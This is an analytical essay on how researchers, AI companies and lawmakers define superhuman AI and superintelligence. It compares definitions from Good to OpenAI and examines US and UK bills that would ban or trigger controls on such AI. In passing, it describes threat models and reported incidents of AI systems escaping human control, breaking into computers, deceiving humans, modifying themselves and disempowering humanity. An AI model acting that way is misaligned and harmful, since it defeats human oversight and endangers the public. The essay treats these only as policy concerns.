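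Suppose a robot entered the decathlon and scored 913 points in every event. Its total of 9,130 would beat Mayer's record, the best all-round score by any person. But Mayer would still have beaten it in five of the ten events, and its time in the 100 metres would be about 10.8 seconds, more than a second slower than Usain Bolt's record.

Mayer's score is about 3,560 points below the combined score for the ten world records. An athlete who matched the best mark any decathlete has achieved in each event would score 10,685. So about 2,000 points of the gap come from the difference between specialists and decathletes at their very best, and the other 1,560 arise because no single decathlete is the best at all ten events.

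It isn't obvious whether the gap is larger or smaller in cognitive work than in athletics. It might be larger because contract law and virology have little in common, whereas several athletic events reward the same speed and strength, and training for the sprint helps with the long jump. It might be smaller because some athletic events require conflicting builds. The bulk that helps a shot-putter is a burden over 1,500 metres, while the main obstacle to mastering both law and virology is time.

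### Why so many people are unbeaten at something

The all-rounder is only one person, and most of the people who could keep an AI from passing the bar under the domain-count form have much lower averages. *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (Wentworth, 2019) explains why there are so many of them. It is very hard to become the world's leading expert in either proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) or macroeconomic modelling, but much easier to become good enough at both that nobody else is better at both. Such a person is on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that anyone who is better in one of the two fields is worse in the other.

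Many more people can be on the frontier of some combination of specialties than can be the best in a single one. If there are 100 specialties, at most 100 people can be the best in one, barring ties. But there are 4,950 pairs of specialties, 161,700 sets of three, and about 10³⁰ combinations of any size, and more than one person can be on the frontier of each.

Many of these titles are worth little. Wentworth gives the example of combining table tennis and sprinting, where there are few useful problems to solve. He also notes that people with similar skills leave each other little "elbow room". If one person is slightly better at statistics and slightly worse at gerontology, and another is the reverse, someone between them is the best choice for only a narrow range of problems. With enough fields on the list, almost anyone is unbeaten in some combination.

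In the bell-curve model, about a million people beat the 3.7 AI in any given field, and around 4,600 beat it in both fields of any given pair. An employer with a problem that needs both fields could still find a better person to hire, though the search might take a while.

The same argument can favour the AI. A cancer patient whose treatment is damaging their heart needs both oncology and cardiology. In the imaginary hospital, the best oncologist and the best cardiologist are each weak in the other's field, while System B is decent at both. Nobody on the staff is better at the two together, so System B may be the best choice for this patient, even though each doctor is better than it in their own field.

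The two doctors could talk to each other, but pooling knowledge has drawbacks. Risha and colleagues found that papers by interdisciplinary teams of generalists had 31% higher odds of being highly disruptive than papers by teams of specialists. A disruptive paper is, roughly, one that later researchers cite without citing the work it built on. Disruption is only one measure of good research, and generalists may differ from specialists in other ways. But the result suggests that knowledge is more useful in one head than spread over several, and a broad AI would have this kind of advantage. An AI could therefore become very useful, or very dangerous, well before it passes the best-specialist test.

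### Whether people are the right yardstick

All of these comparisons use human performance as the scale. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They see human ability as a set of specialisations that evolution shaped for survival, and argue that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, who is good at chess compared with other people but far worse than a program that isn't difficult to write. On this view, a list of human domains scored against human experts covers a small part of what intelligence could be.

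Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The burden of knowledge supports this reply, because someone who could learn any of 292 fields but in practice publishes in only four is general only in a rather theoretical sense.

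Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead measuring how quickly a system learns new skills. They accept that human performance can be a useful reference point early in development, but warn that focusing on it too much may lead researchers to pursue the wrong goal.

That would be difficult to use in a law, though it may be good advice for researchers. A legislator, a judge and a voter can all understand "better than the best cardiologist", whereas a speed of learning means little until someone has chosen the tasks, the starting point and the unit. The proposal also leaves open whether the comparison is with the best specialists, since its goal is a system that can adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do".

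There is also a reason to compare AI with people that doesn't depend on how general people are. Those who want to halt AI development before superintelligence mostly worry that people will lose control to systems that outperform them. That risk depends on how capable AI is relative to people, just as a person's chance of beating a machine at chess depends on their relative skill, even if both might be poor players by some absolute standard.

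This reply answers only part of the objection. A list of human domains leaves out abilities that no human has, so an AI could acquire a dangerous one without surpassing humans in any more of the listed domains. A human standard can also change over time, because the best specialists of 2036 will know more and have better tools than those of 2026. Genewein and colleagues avoid this second problem by defining superintelligence relative to human experts with the technology of 2010. A law could also specify a year for the comparison.

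## Which comparison researchers and AI companies have in mind

A definition of superhuman AI needs to specify whom the AI must outperform, on what share of tasks, and by how much. Researchers and companies have written such definitions since 1965, both for superintelligence and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually a lower bar. Nearly all of them specify the share of tasks, but only some make clear whom the AI must outperform.

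### The best human brains

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Such a machine must surpass every person in every intellectual activity, so it has to beat the best specialist in each field whether we compare it person by person or field by field.

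Good's best-known argument has a gap because he did not mention groups. He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. But teams design most complicated machines. A system that beats every individual designer might not beat a good team, although many copies of it working together probably would.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that a superintelligence is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He probably meant the best brains in each field, because his examples of fields include scientific creativity and social skills, and the best brain for one is seldom the best for the other. The phrase could in principle also mean one fixed set of geniuses, whom the AI must beat even in subjects they never studied.

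Bostrom also explained why a company or the scientific community is not a superintelligence. Both can do things that no individual can, but neither is a single intellect, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A large group is therefore not always harder to outperform than one person, unless its best member can act for it.

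Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) included a similar definition, in which superintelligence "vastly outperforms the best human brains". The definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* omits the best brains and requires the machine to greatly exceed the performance of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The change may have been stylistic, but it removed the only words that specified which humans the machine had to outperform. A discussion guide to the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, raised the same difficulty about the phrase "human-level AI", asking which humans the AI had to equal, and how many.

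The large margin in Bostrom's 2014 wording, "greatly exceeds", closes much of the gap between the two readings. In the bell-curve model with eight billion people, 20 fields and a correlation of 0.3, a smooth AI had to score 5.5 in every field to beat each person in 19 fields, and about 6.3 to beat the best specialists. If it must beat each person by a margin *m*, the first figure rises to 5.5 + *m*, so any margin above 0.8 standard deviations takes it past the specialists too. "Greatly exceeds" surely means at least that much. If the AI must beat each person in only "most" fields, it needs 3.8 + *m*, and the margin would have to be 2.5 to reach the specialists' level. Bostrom's wording therefore sets nearly the same threshold on either reading, whereas a definition with "most" and no margin sets two very different ones.

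### How companies have worded it

AGI began as a more practical idea. *AGI*, a short overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes a 1997 paper on international security that defined the term as AI that can take on nearly all the industrial and military work that would otherwise require human intelligence. The comparison is with whoever would otherwise have done the job, usually a typical specialist.

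OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying which humans. The definition makes more sense if the AI is compared in each job with the people who do that job. Since employers mostly hire ordinary practitioners, the comparison is again most likely with the typical specialist. If the AI were instead compared with one person at a time, it could meet the definition while doing every job too badly for any employer to want it. A tax adviser, for example, is untrained for nearly every other job, so an AI that was slightly better than an untrained person at every job would outperform the adviser at most economically valuable work. It would outperform everyone else in the same way.

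Any list of the work that counts toward the charter's quota needs a date, because economically valuable work changes over time. *Superintelligence Reading Group* points out that almost everyone once worked in farming. If AI becomes human-level by replacing most people in their jobs, then that happened long ago, and farm machinery might count as human-level AI.

Some commercial definitions use economic results instead of a comparison with people. METR mentions two, AI that generates $100 billion in profits and AI that makes the world economy grow by 10%. Both would be easier to check, but an AI could reach either figure by being cheap rather than better than anyone.

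In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that AI systems could conceivably "exceed expert skill level in most domains" within ten years. Nobody is an expert in most domains, so this comparison must be with different experts in different fields. But those experts need not be the best in their fields. If an ordinary consultant in each department of the imaginary hospital scored 70, System B's score of 75 would exceed expert skill level in all four departments, even though the best doctor in each scores higher.

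Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, avoided the word AGI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and instead described "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. This could mean the same laureate in every field or a different one for each. The first standard is much easier to meet, because a laureate in medicine may be a poor programmer. Amodei's examples suggest the second, since the AI he describes can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and an AI could beat a biologist at mathematics without being able to do either. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics or programming, so he presumably had people of similar standing in mind. This standard is slightly lower than the best specialist in each field, because a field has several living laureates and only one can be the best.

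### Definitions that name the opponent

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces "human level" with percentiles. Evaluators rank the AI among adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare its English writing only with that of fluent English writers. "Emerging" AI is about equal to an unskilled person. "Competent" AI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" AI reaches the 90th, and "Superhuman" AI outperforms all of them. Evaluators rank the AI separately on each task, so the top level is a form of the best-specialist test.

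Comparing an AI only with skilled people raises the bar a great deal. Suppose one adult in 1,000 can read a heart scan, and an AI reads them better than half of those adults. The AI is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but at the 99.95th percentile of all adults. It would be rated "Competent" on the DeepMind scale, though a newspaper could call it superhuman.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues chose a single well-educated adult as their comparison. This is a much lower bar, because such an adult has no special training in most fields. METR notes that AGI is commonly defined as AI that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. For its own use, it adopts a higher standard, under which AGI automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

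Anthony Aguirre sets the highest bar for AGI. Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new skills. Aguirre says that no human has this type of intelligence, and that only a large collection of top experts, if combined, would have it. Below full AGI are "human-competitive" AI, at the level of an average person, and "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks as well as an expert but with limited autonomy.

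Some of Aguirre's illustrations describe a less capable system than his definition does. He asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of combined into one. Such a person would be at the frontier of perhaps ten fields and fairly ordinary in the rest. He also writes that full AGI could do a reader's job at least as well as the reader does, if the job is mostly done by computer or phone. For most readers, that is a comparison with a typical specialist.

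Aguirre's threshold for superintelligence is a group comparison, in which AI must outperform collective human expertise across all domains. He pictures the minimum as a large number of AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, coordinate extremely well and run at 100 times human speed. The AI can be superior in generality, quality, speed or something else. A huge team of expert-level AIs might therefore qualify because of its speed, but that speed would not count in a comparison that excludes it.

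### Twice as far above the best

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term AGI because people define it differently. Wording can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the group cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses two milestones instead. The first is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the best-specialist test with draws counted as wins. The second, superintelligence, has to be better than the best humans by a definite amount. The gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional:

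*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median))

Here *s* is a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations above the median. The median professional is at zero, so the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is.

An AI's distance above the median is hard to measure when no person comes close to it. To address this, the group imagines drawing as many professionals as necessary from parallel Earths. Evaluators would find the share of them that the AI outperforms, then convert that share to a position on a bell curve.

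The result depends on how many people enter the profession. The best of 10,000 people is about 3.7 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence would need to be 11.2 above it. The best of a million is about 4.8 above, which raises the requirement to 14.3. An AI could then count as a superintelligence in a small profession while an equally impressive AI in a large profession would not. To prevent this, the group defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if all of them had trained for the task. Fewer than one person in 10²⁸ would reach even the lower figure of 11.2, so the definition can guide a discussion, but nobody could measure it directly.

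The AI Futures Project also has versions of both milestones based on jobs. AI reaches the first when it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, though it need not do all the jobs at once. This looks easier than matching top experts, because employers could automate a job with an AI that is only as good as the typical person who holds it, and the jobs that require a top expert might all fall in the remaining 5%. The superintelligence version avoids this problem by requiring the AI to do the same jobs at the level set by the formula.

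### From the median person to a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask "compared to which humans?" but decline to discuss it at length. They treat intelligence as a continuum and consider the exact positions of AGI and superintelligence on it less important than the large distance between them.

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models are already far better than people at many tasks, so the first AGI by this definition will be superhuman in some respects. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level from *Levels of AGI*, but that level uses the median skilled adult. For reading heart scans, that means someone who does it for a living, while the median person cannot do it at all.

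Some researchers and AI companies compare superintelligence with large groups of experts, partly because one AI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it isn't obvious whether to compare that with a person or an organisation. If the AI outperforms both, there is no need to choose.

The group they describe is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 20,000 experts working on one problem for ten years would put in 200,000 years of work. The AI must reliably do better than the group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

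A system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, falls between the two definitions. Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, and don't give it a separate name. An AI that only just passed the best-specialist test would also fall between the definitions, as would Aguirre's full AGI. Genewein and colleagues' two terms therefore don't capture the most important distinction for a trigger.

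No evaluator could stage the contest, since it would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years. Open problems offer a partial substitute. If researchers in a field have failed to solve a problem for a decade, an AI that solves it has outperformed roughly the kind of group the contest requires, on that one task. Genewein and colleagues mention several AI results in mathematics and computer science, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. But very few open problems have ever had 20,000 people working on them, and much cognitive work, such as running a company or treating a patient, does not consist of solving open problems.

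### When people get better tools

A threshold based on human performance rises over time, because better tools and education make people more capable. Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people could pass any test by building a superintelligence and using it to solve the task. Limiting the experts to the technology of 2010 rules this out, since even tens of thousands of them could not build one in ten years.

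By contrast, OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, announced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, gave the definition as outperforming the smartest humans and didn't mention AI assistance.

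The assistance makes a large difference, and its size depends on which AI the humans may use. Suppose a cardiologist would score 90 alone and the AI under test scores 95. If she may consult that same AI, she can submit its answers and also score 95. In general, a sensible human with access to the AI scores at least the higher of their two separate scores. The AI can therefore tie with the assisted human but cannot win, unless the human lowers the score by overruling correct answers.

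If an AI only has to match a team of humans and AI, it passes when the humans have nothing left to add. Genewein and colleagues call a similar definition "human obsolescence", meaning that the AI alone performs virtually as well as the AI together with a large group of humans. They reject it for their own paper because it might be much harder to meet than their main definition, if people with AI can keep improving on what AI does alone. They also think it encourages the mistaken idea that people would no longer be needed. In their view, even an AI that needs no help with the thinking would still need people to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

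A more practical rule would let the human use an older AI, such as the best one from two years earlier. The test would then partly measure how fast AI is improving, since a new AI could fail just because the older one was also very good.

OpenAI's phrase "the smartest humans" is also ambiguous because "smart" usually refers to high general ability. The smartest person in a hospital need not be its best cardiologist. The phrase can therefore mean all-rounders, which makes OpenAI's definition of superintelligence the closest to the single-person test. Giving an all-rounder an AI assistant would then matter even more, since the assistant would cover the subjects that person knows least about.

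OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, Constantin reports. If human abilities grow mainly because people have better AI, progress in AI would raise the limit on AI. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, so the relevant humans seem to be the ones who oversee AI. They may be neither all-rounders nor the best specialists. The company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Perplexity makes it easy to compare two models, but a limit relative to people would also require working out where people fall on that scale.

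The threshold can also fall. If cardiologists rely on AI for a decade and get out of practice, an AI that has not improved might overtake the best of them.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Opponent | Quota | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI** | | | |
| 1997 definition quoted by METR | Whoever would otherwise do the job | Essentially any industrial or military operation | None |
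| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "Humans", probably typical specialists | Most economically valuable work | None |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" (2023) | Median skilled adult | A wide range of tasks | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | One well-educated adult | All ten abilities | None |
| METR's own definition | Experts | Vast majority of non-physical work | None |
| Keep the Future Human, "full" AGI (2025) | Top experts | Essentially all tasks | None |
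| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Median person | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| **Other names** | | | |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" (2024) | A Nobel Prize winner, probably one per field | Most relevant fields | Smarter |
| AI Futures Project, first milestone (2025) | Top experts | Virtually all tasks | None |
| **Superintelligence** | | | |
| Good (1965) | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far ahead |
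| Bostrom (1998) | Best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Bostrom's book (2014) | "Humans" | Virtually all domains | Greatly ahead |
| OpenAI (2023) | Experts | Most domains | Ahead |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Superhuman" (2023) | All skilled adults | A wide range of tasks | Ahead |
| Keep the Future Human (2025) | Collective human expertise | All domains | Far ahead |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | Best humans | Virtually all tasks | Twice the gap between best and median |
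| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Tens of thousands of experts working together | Virtually all tasks | Reliably ahead, and about ten times faster |
| OpenAI (2026) | Smartest humans with AI assistance | Not given | Ahead |

"Superintelligence" usually means an AI that beats at least the best specialist. Six of the nine definitions clearly require this, and two of those six require beating a group. Bostrom's 2014 definition requires nearly the same thing because of the margin it sets. OpenAI's two definitions are the exceptions, since the 2023 one refers only to experts and the 2026 one might refer to all-rounders.

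"AGI" usually refers to a lower threshold, but definitions compare it with anyone from the median person to the top experts in every field. Aguirre's full AGI would meet the best-specialist threshold, while AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it could perform worse than every competent professional in the world. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the comparison group from the term alone.

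None of the definitions of superintelligence clearly sets the threshold at being better than any one person overall. When a definition can be read that way, it is because the wording is loose. The loosest definitions come from companies and their leaders, and use "most" without making clear whom the AI must outperform.

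## Which comparison proposed bans and triggers intend

Campaigners and lawmakers, like the companies, have mostly written "human" or "humans" without saying which humans an AI should be compared with, which a law would need to specify. A few have avoided the problem by using a different test, such as whether an AI could defeat an army or how much computing power its developer used.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

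The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It appeared in October 2025 and has more than 70,000 signatures. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The call itself does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes AI companies' goal as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

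Both tests fit these words. The few tasks on which the AI may lose could be the same for everyone, or they could differ from person to person, so that a virologist still beats it at virology and a tax lawyer at tax law. "All humans" could also mean everyone together, as in "all the villagers built the church", in which case the AI would have to outperform people working as a group.

The word "significantly" makes the choice matter less, just as "greatly exceeds" does in Bostrom's 2014 definition. An AI that beat each person by a clear margin on nearly all tasks would probably beat the specialists too.

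The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, has neither that word nor the high quota. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". In the bell-curve model, an AI compared with one person at a time could meet that definition while more than half a million people were still better than it in any given field. Someone who signed after reading only the press release could have had a much weaker system in mind than someone who read the Statement's own site.

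The organisers probably mean the stronger system. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, defined superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human* as AI that outperforms collective human expertise, which is a comparison with a group. "Most" in the press release looks like a loose summary of "essentially all". Supporters have said more about what would happen next than about whom the AI would outperform. The actor Stephen Fry, quoted in the press release, warned of a power that people could neither understand nor control. His worry is about control, and outperforming every specialist might be neither necessary nor sufficient to make a system uncontrollable.

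The Statement also differs from a trigger because it would prohibit *development*. A company could violate the ban by trying to build a system that meets the definition, even if its current model was still far below the threshold. If the definition meant better than any one person overall, the forbidden goal would be closer, and more of today's research would look like an attempt to reach it.

Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a group that lobbies for a ban in several countries. Miotti's TIME article *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans "across all cognitive tasks". If "humans" means everyone, "all" removes the ambiguity between the two comparisons, because the system must beat every person at every task. It also creates a loophole, since a system that remained bad at one odd task would not qualify.

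Among these campaigns, only Stop AI, a civil resistance group, names its comparison. It demands a permanent ban on AGI, which it defines as AI that is generally more intelligent and economically productive than "any one human across all domains". This is a single-person test, and "generally" suggests the total-score form. Stop AI uses "superintelligence" for AI that vastly outperforms all of human intelligence. It sets its ban at the lower level, AGI, because it expects AGI to turn into superintelligence quickly. At least one proposed ban therefore intends the easier test, and its supporters chose that test deliberately to leave room for error.

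### A bill that defines superintelligence but does not ban it

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put a definition into the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in September 2025 as S. 2938. It covers AI that has all of these characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- The AI can make a device or program work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and with broad objectives.
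- It can make the device or program "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may give the device or program the capacity to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

An AI that outperformed every living specialist but needed instructions at each step would fall outside this definition, unless its developer could easily make it autonomous.

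The comparison with people is loose. An AI only has to match people, and only in "most" domains, meaning just over half, although an earlier section of the bill describes AI as advancing toward human-level capabilities in "virtually all domains". The examples of domains are decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour, which are abilities everyone uses rather than specialist fields. These examples make a comparison with people in general a little more natural than one with the best specialists, but the senators may not have considered the question.

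The phrase "domains or tasks" adds another difficulty because counting domains and counting tasks can give different results. Suppose evaluators divide cognitive work into 20 domains and write 1,000 test tasks, 600 of them in mathematics and programming because a computer can mark those. An AI that wins all 600 and loses everything else has won most of the tasks but only two of the 20 domains. The word "or" suggests that winning most of the tasks would be enough.

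This ambiguity does little harm in S. 2938, because the definition doesn't trigger a halt. The bill's duties depend on computing power. Anyone who develops a system with more than 10²⁶ training operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, data or model weights on request. The penalty for releasing such a system without complying would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would draw up options, including nationalisation, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". An official unsure which humans the definition meant could report on both tests.

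### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A year later, a bill whose penalties include prison used very similar wording. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493. Their summary from the time of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

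The Sanders–Casar summary shares most of its wording with the Hawley–Blumenthal definition in S. 2938. But under S. 2938 an AI must meet all three conditions, and the comparison with people is only one of them. In the summary, that comparison is enough by itself, so the AI need not be autonomous or able to modify itself. The quota is also weaker, because "a broad range" need not be a majority. Five fields out of 20 might count if they were as different as law, chemistry, music, accounting and translation.

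The required share of domains seems to have risen by the time the sponsors introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill text covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". Neither version specifies which humans a system must beat. An Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), shortened the definition to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and many readers will know it only in that form.

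The sponsors' public statements don't settle the question either. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments. Sanders told Cappelletti that an AI "smarter than human beings" could act independently of human control, and Casar called for a ban on systems "too powerful to control". The sponsors evidently care most about control, which the definition addresses directly in the part about disempowering humanity. The comparison with human performance seems to be an indirect way to cover the same systems, so the sponsors may have seen no need to choose between the best specialist and any one person overall.

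The bill also contains two restrictions that don't depend on whether a system outperforms humans. The first would pause advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Stan reports that this pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal figure. The second would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. At the bill's launch, Casar highlighted several such traits, including a system's capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

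Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw models that companies are developing today. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that displays even one of six precursor traits. These include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to break into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can do both. Schlangen grants that it is debatable whether AI now speeds up research enough to meet the "greatly accelerate" standard, but points out that "automate" has no such qualification.

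This argument is strong, but it depends entirely on the precursor list. It would be equally strong if the bill defined superintelligence as AI that beats the best specialist in every field, because a system can automate research or break into a computer well before it reaches that level. The argument therefore has no bearing on whether today's models count as superintelligence. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

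The sponsors would probably not see the bill's reach as a mistake. Their announcement cites recent cases in which AI systems escaped human control and broke into other companies' computers, as well as promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause in certain circumstances. Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises. Under the September summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and destruction would apply only to superintelligence itself, so a developer might be able to keep a model with a precursor trait by removing the trait. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs.

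Some people who share the sponsors' concerns still want something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was needed. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### How a court might read "human"

If Congress passed a ban worded like this, a company or prosecutor would eventually ask a court to decide which humans an AI must outperform for the ban to apply. American judges usually begin with the ordinary meaning of the words.

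"Human performance" can mean what people typically do or the best that any person has done, and which meaning people understand may depend on the verb. Most people would agree that a robot jogging at 10 kilometres an hour matches human running speed. Fewer would agree that a robot running at 30 exceeds it, since the best sprinters are faster. If a law applies to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance, AI developers have to consider the lower of these standards, because matching is enough.

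The ordinary meaning gives less support to the single-person test. To find out whether an AI exceeds human performance across most domains, an evaluator would naturally take the domains one at a time and look up how well people do in each. Nothing in the phrase implies that the AI should be compared with the same person in every domain. The Statement on Superintelligence gives more support to the single-person reading because it refers to "all humans", which at least suggests comparing the AI with each person in turn. The most natural dispute over the US bills is therefore whether to compare the AI with the typical specialist in each field or the best one.

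Judges also read a definition together with the rest of the law, and they try to avoid readings that leave part of the law without effect. If matching typical people in most fields were enough for superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill, and today's advanced systems do that, the permanent ban would already apply to many of the systems that the bill only pauses.

A court would also give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a law against chemical weapons to charge a woman who put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle. The law's definition was broad enough to cover this, but the Supreme Court rejected the charge, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. A defendant could similarly argue that nobody would call an AI superintelligent for being as good as an average accountant.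 A prosecutor could reply that Congress wrote its own definition to avoid arguments about the word.

The bill's purpose supports a lower threshold. The sponsors want to stop development before people lose control, and waiting until an AI outperforms the best experts could be too late. But a judge would hesitate to lower the threshold for this reason, since the bill deals with dangerous systems separately in its precursor list and in the part about disempowering humanity.

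Under the *rule of lenity*, American courts read a criminal law narrowly, in the defendant's favour, if serious doubt remains about its meaning. This gives people fair warning of what could send them to prison. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane because the law referred to a "self-propelled vehicle", which called to mind something that runs on land. Judges disagree about how much doubt the rule requires, and many treat it as a last resort. If it applied, it would favour the best-specialist test, which makes the fewest systems illegal.

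This reading would probably hold outside criminal trials too. The Supreme Court explained in *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004) that a law with both criminal and civil uses must mean the same thing in each. So the new department could not easily impose fines using a lower threshold than the one prosecutors had to prove.

The department could try to settle this with a rule naming the specialists, the domains and the quota. Before *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They now decide for themselves what the law means, though Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term. A ban that expressly gave the department this power would be much easier to apply than one that left the courts to define "human".

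Courts can also strike down an extremely vague criminal law, because the US Constitution requires it to give ordinary people a fair idea of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause about crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, which judges had been unable to apply consistently for years. A law that used the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" would be more open to such a challenge than one that used "most", though judges uphold many laws with inexact words such as "reasonable".

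### A British bill about armies and police

The UK's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the country's security and makes no comparison with people's skills. ControlAI drafted the bill, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Under clause 3, superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

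This resembles a group test, since the armed forces alone have well over 100,000 members with equipment, training and a chain of command. But the AI doesn't have to outperform them in many domains. An AI that was superb at hacking and poor at everything else might qualify if it could shut down military communications. An AI that was better than the best specialists in medicine, history and contract law could still pose no threat to the police. The definition is closer to the danger that worries campaigners than any list of examinations could be. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported a speech in which a supporter of the bill described such an AI as a rogue power inside the country's own data centres, able to seize critical infrastructure.

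It also isn't clear from the draft whether an AI must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. The clause lists them with "and" and refers to "authorities" in the plural. But under the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, plural words in a law include the singular unless the context shows otherwise, so one might be enough. An AI that could evade a police force is much less formidable than one that could defeat the army, though the requirement of serious damage to national security narrows the difference somewhat.

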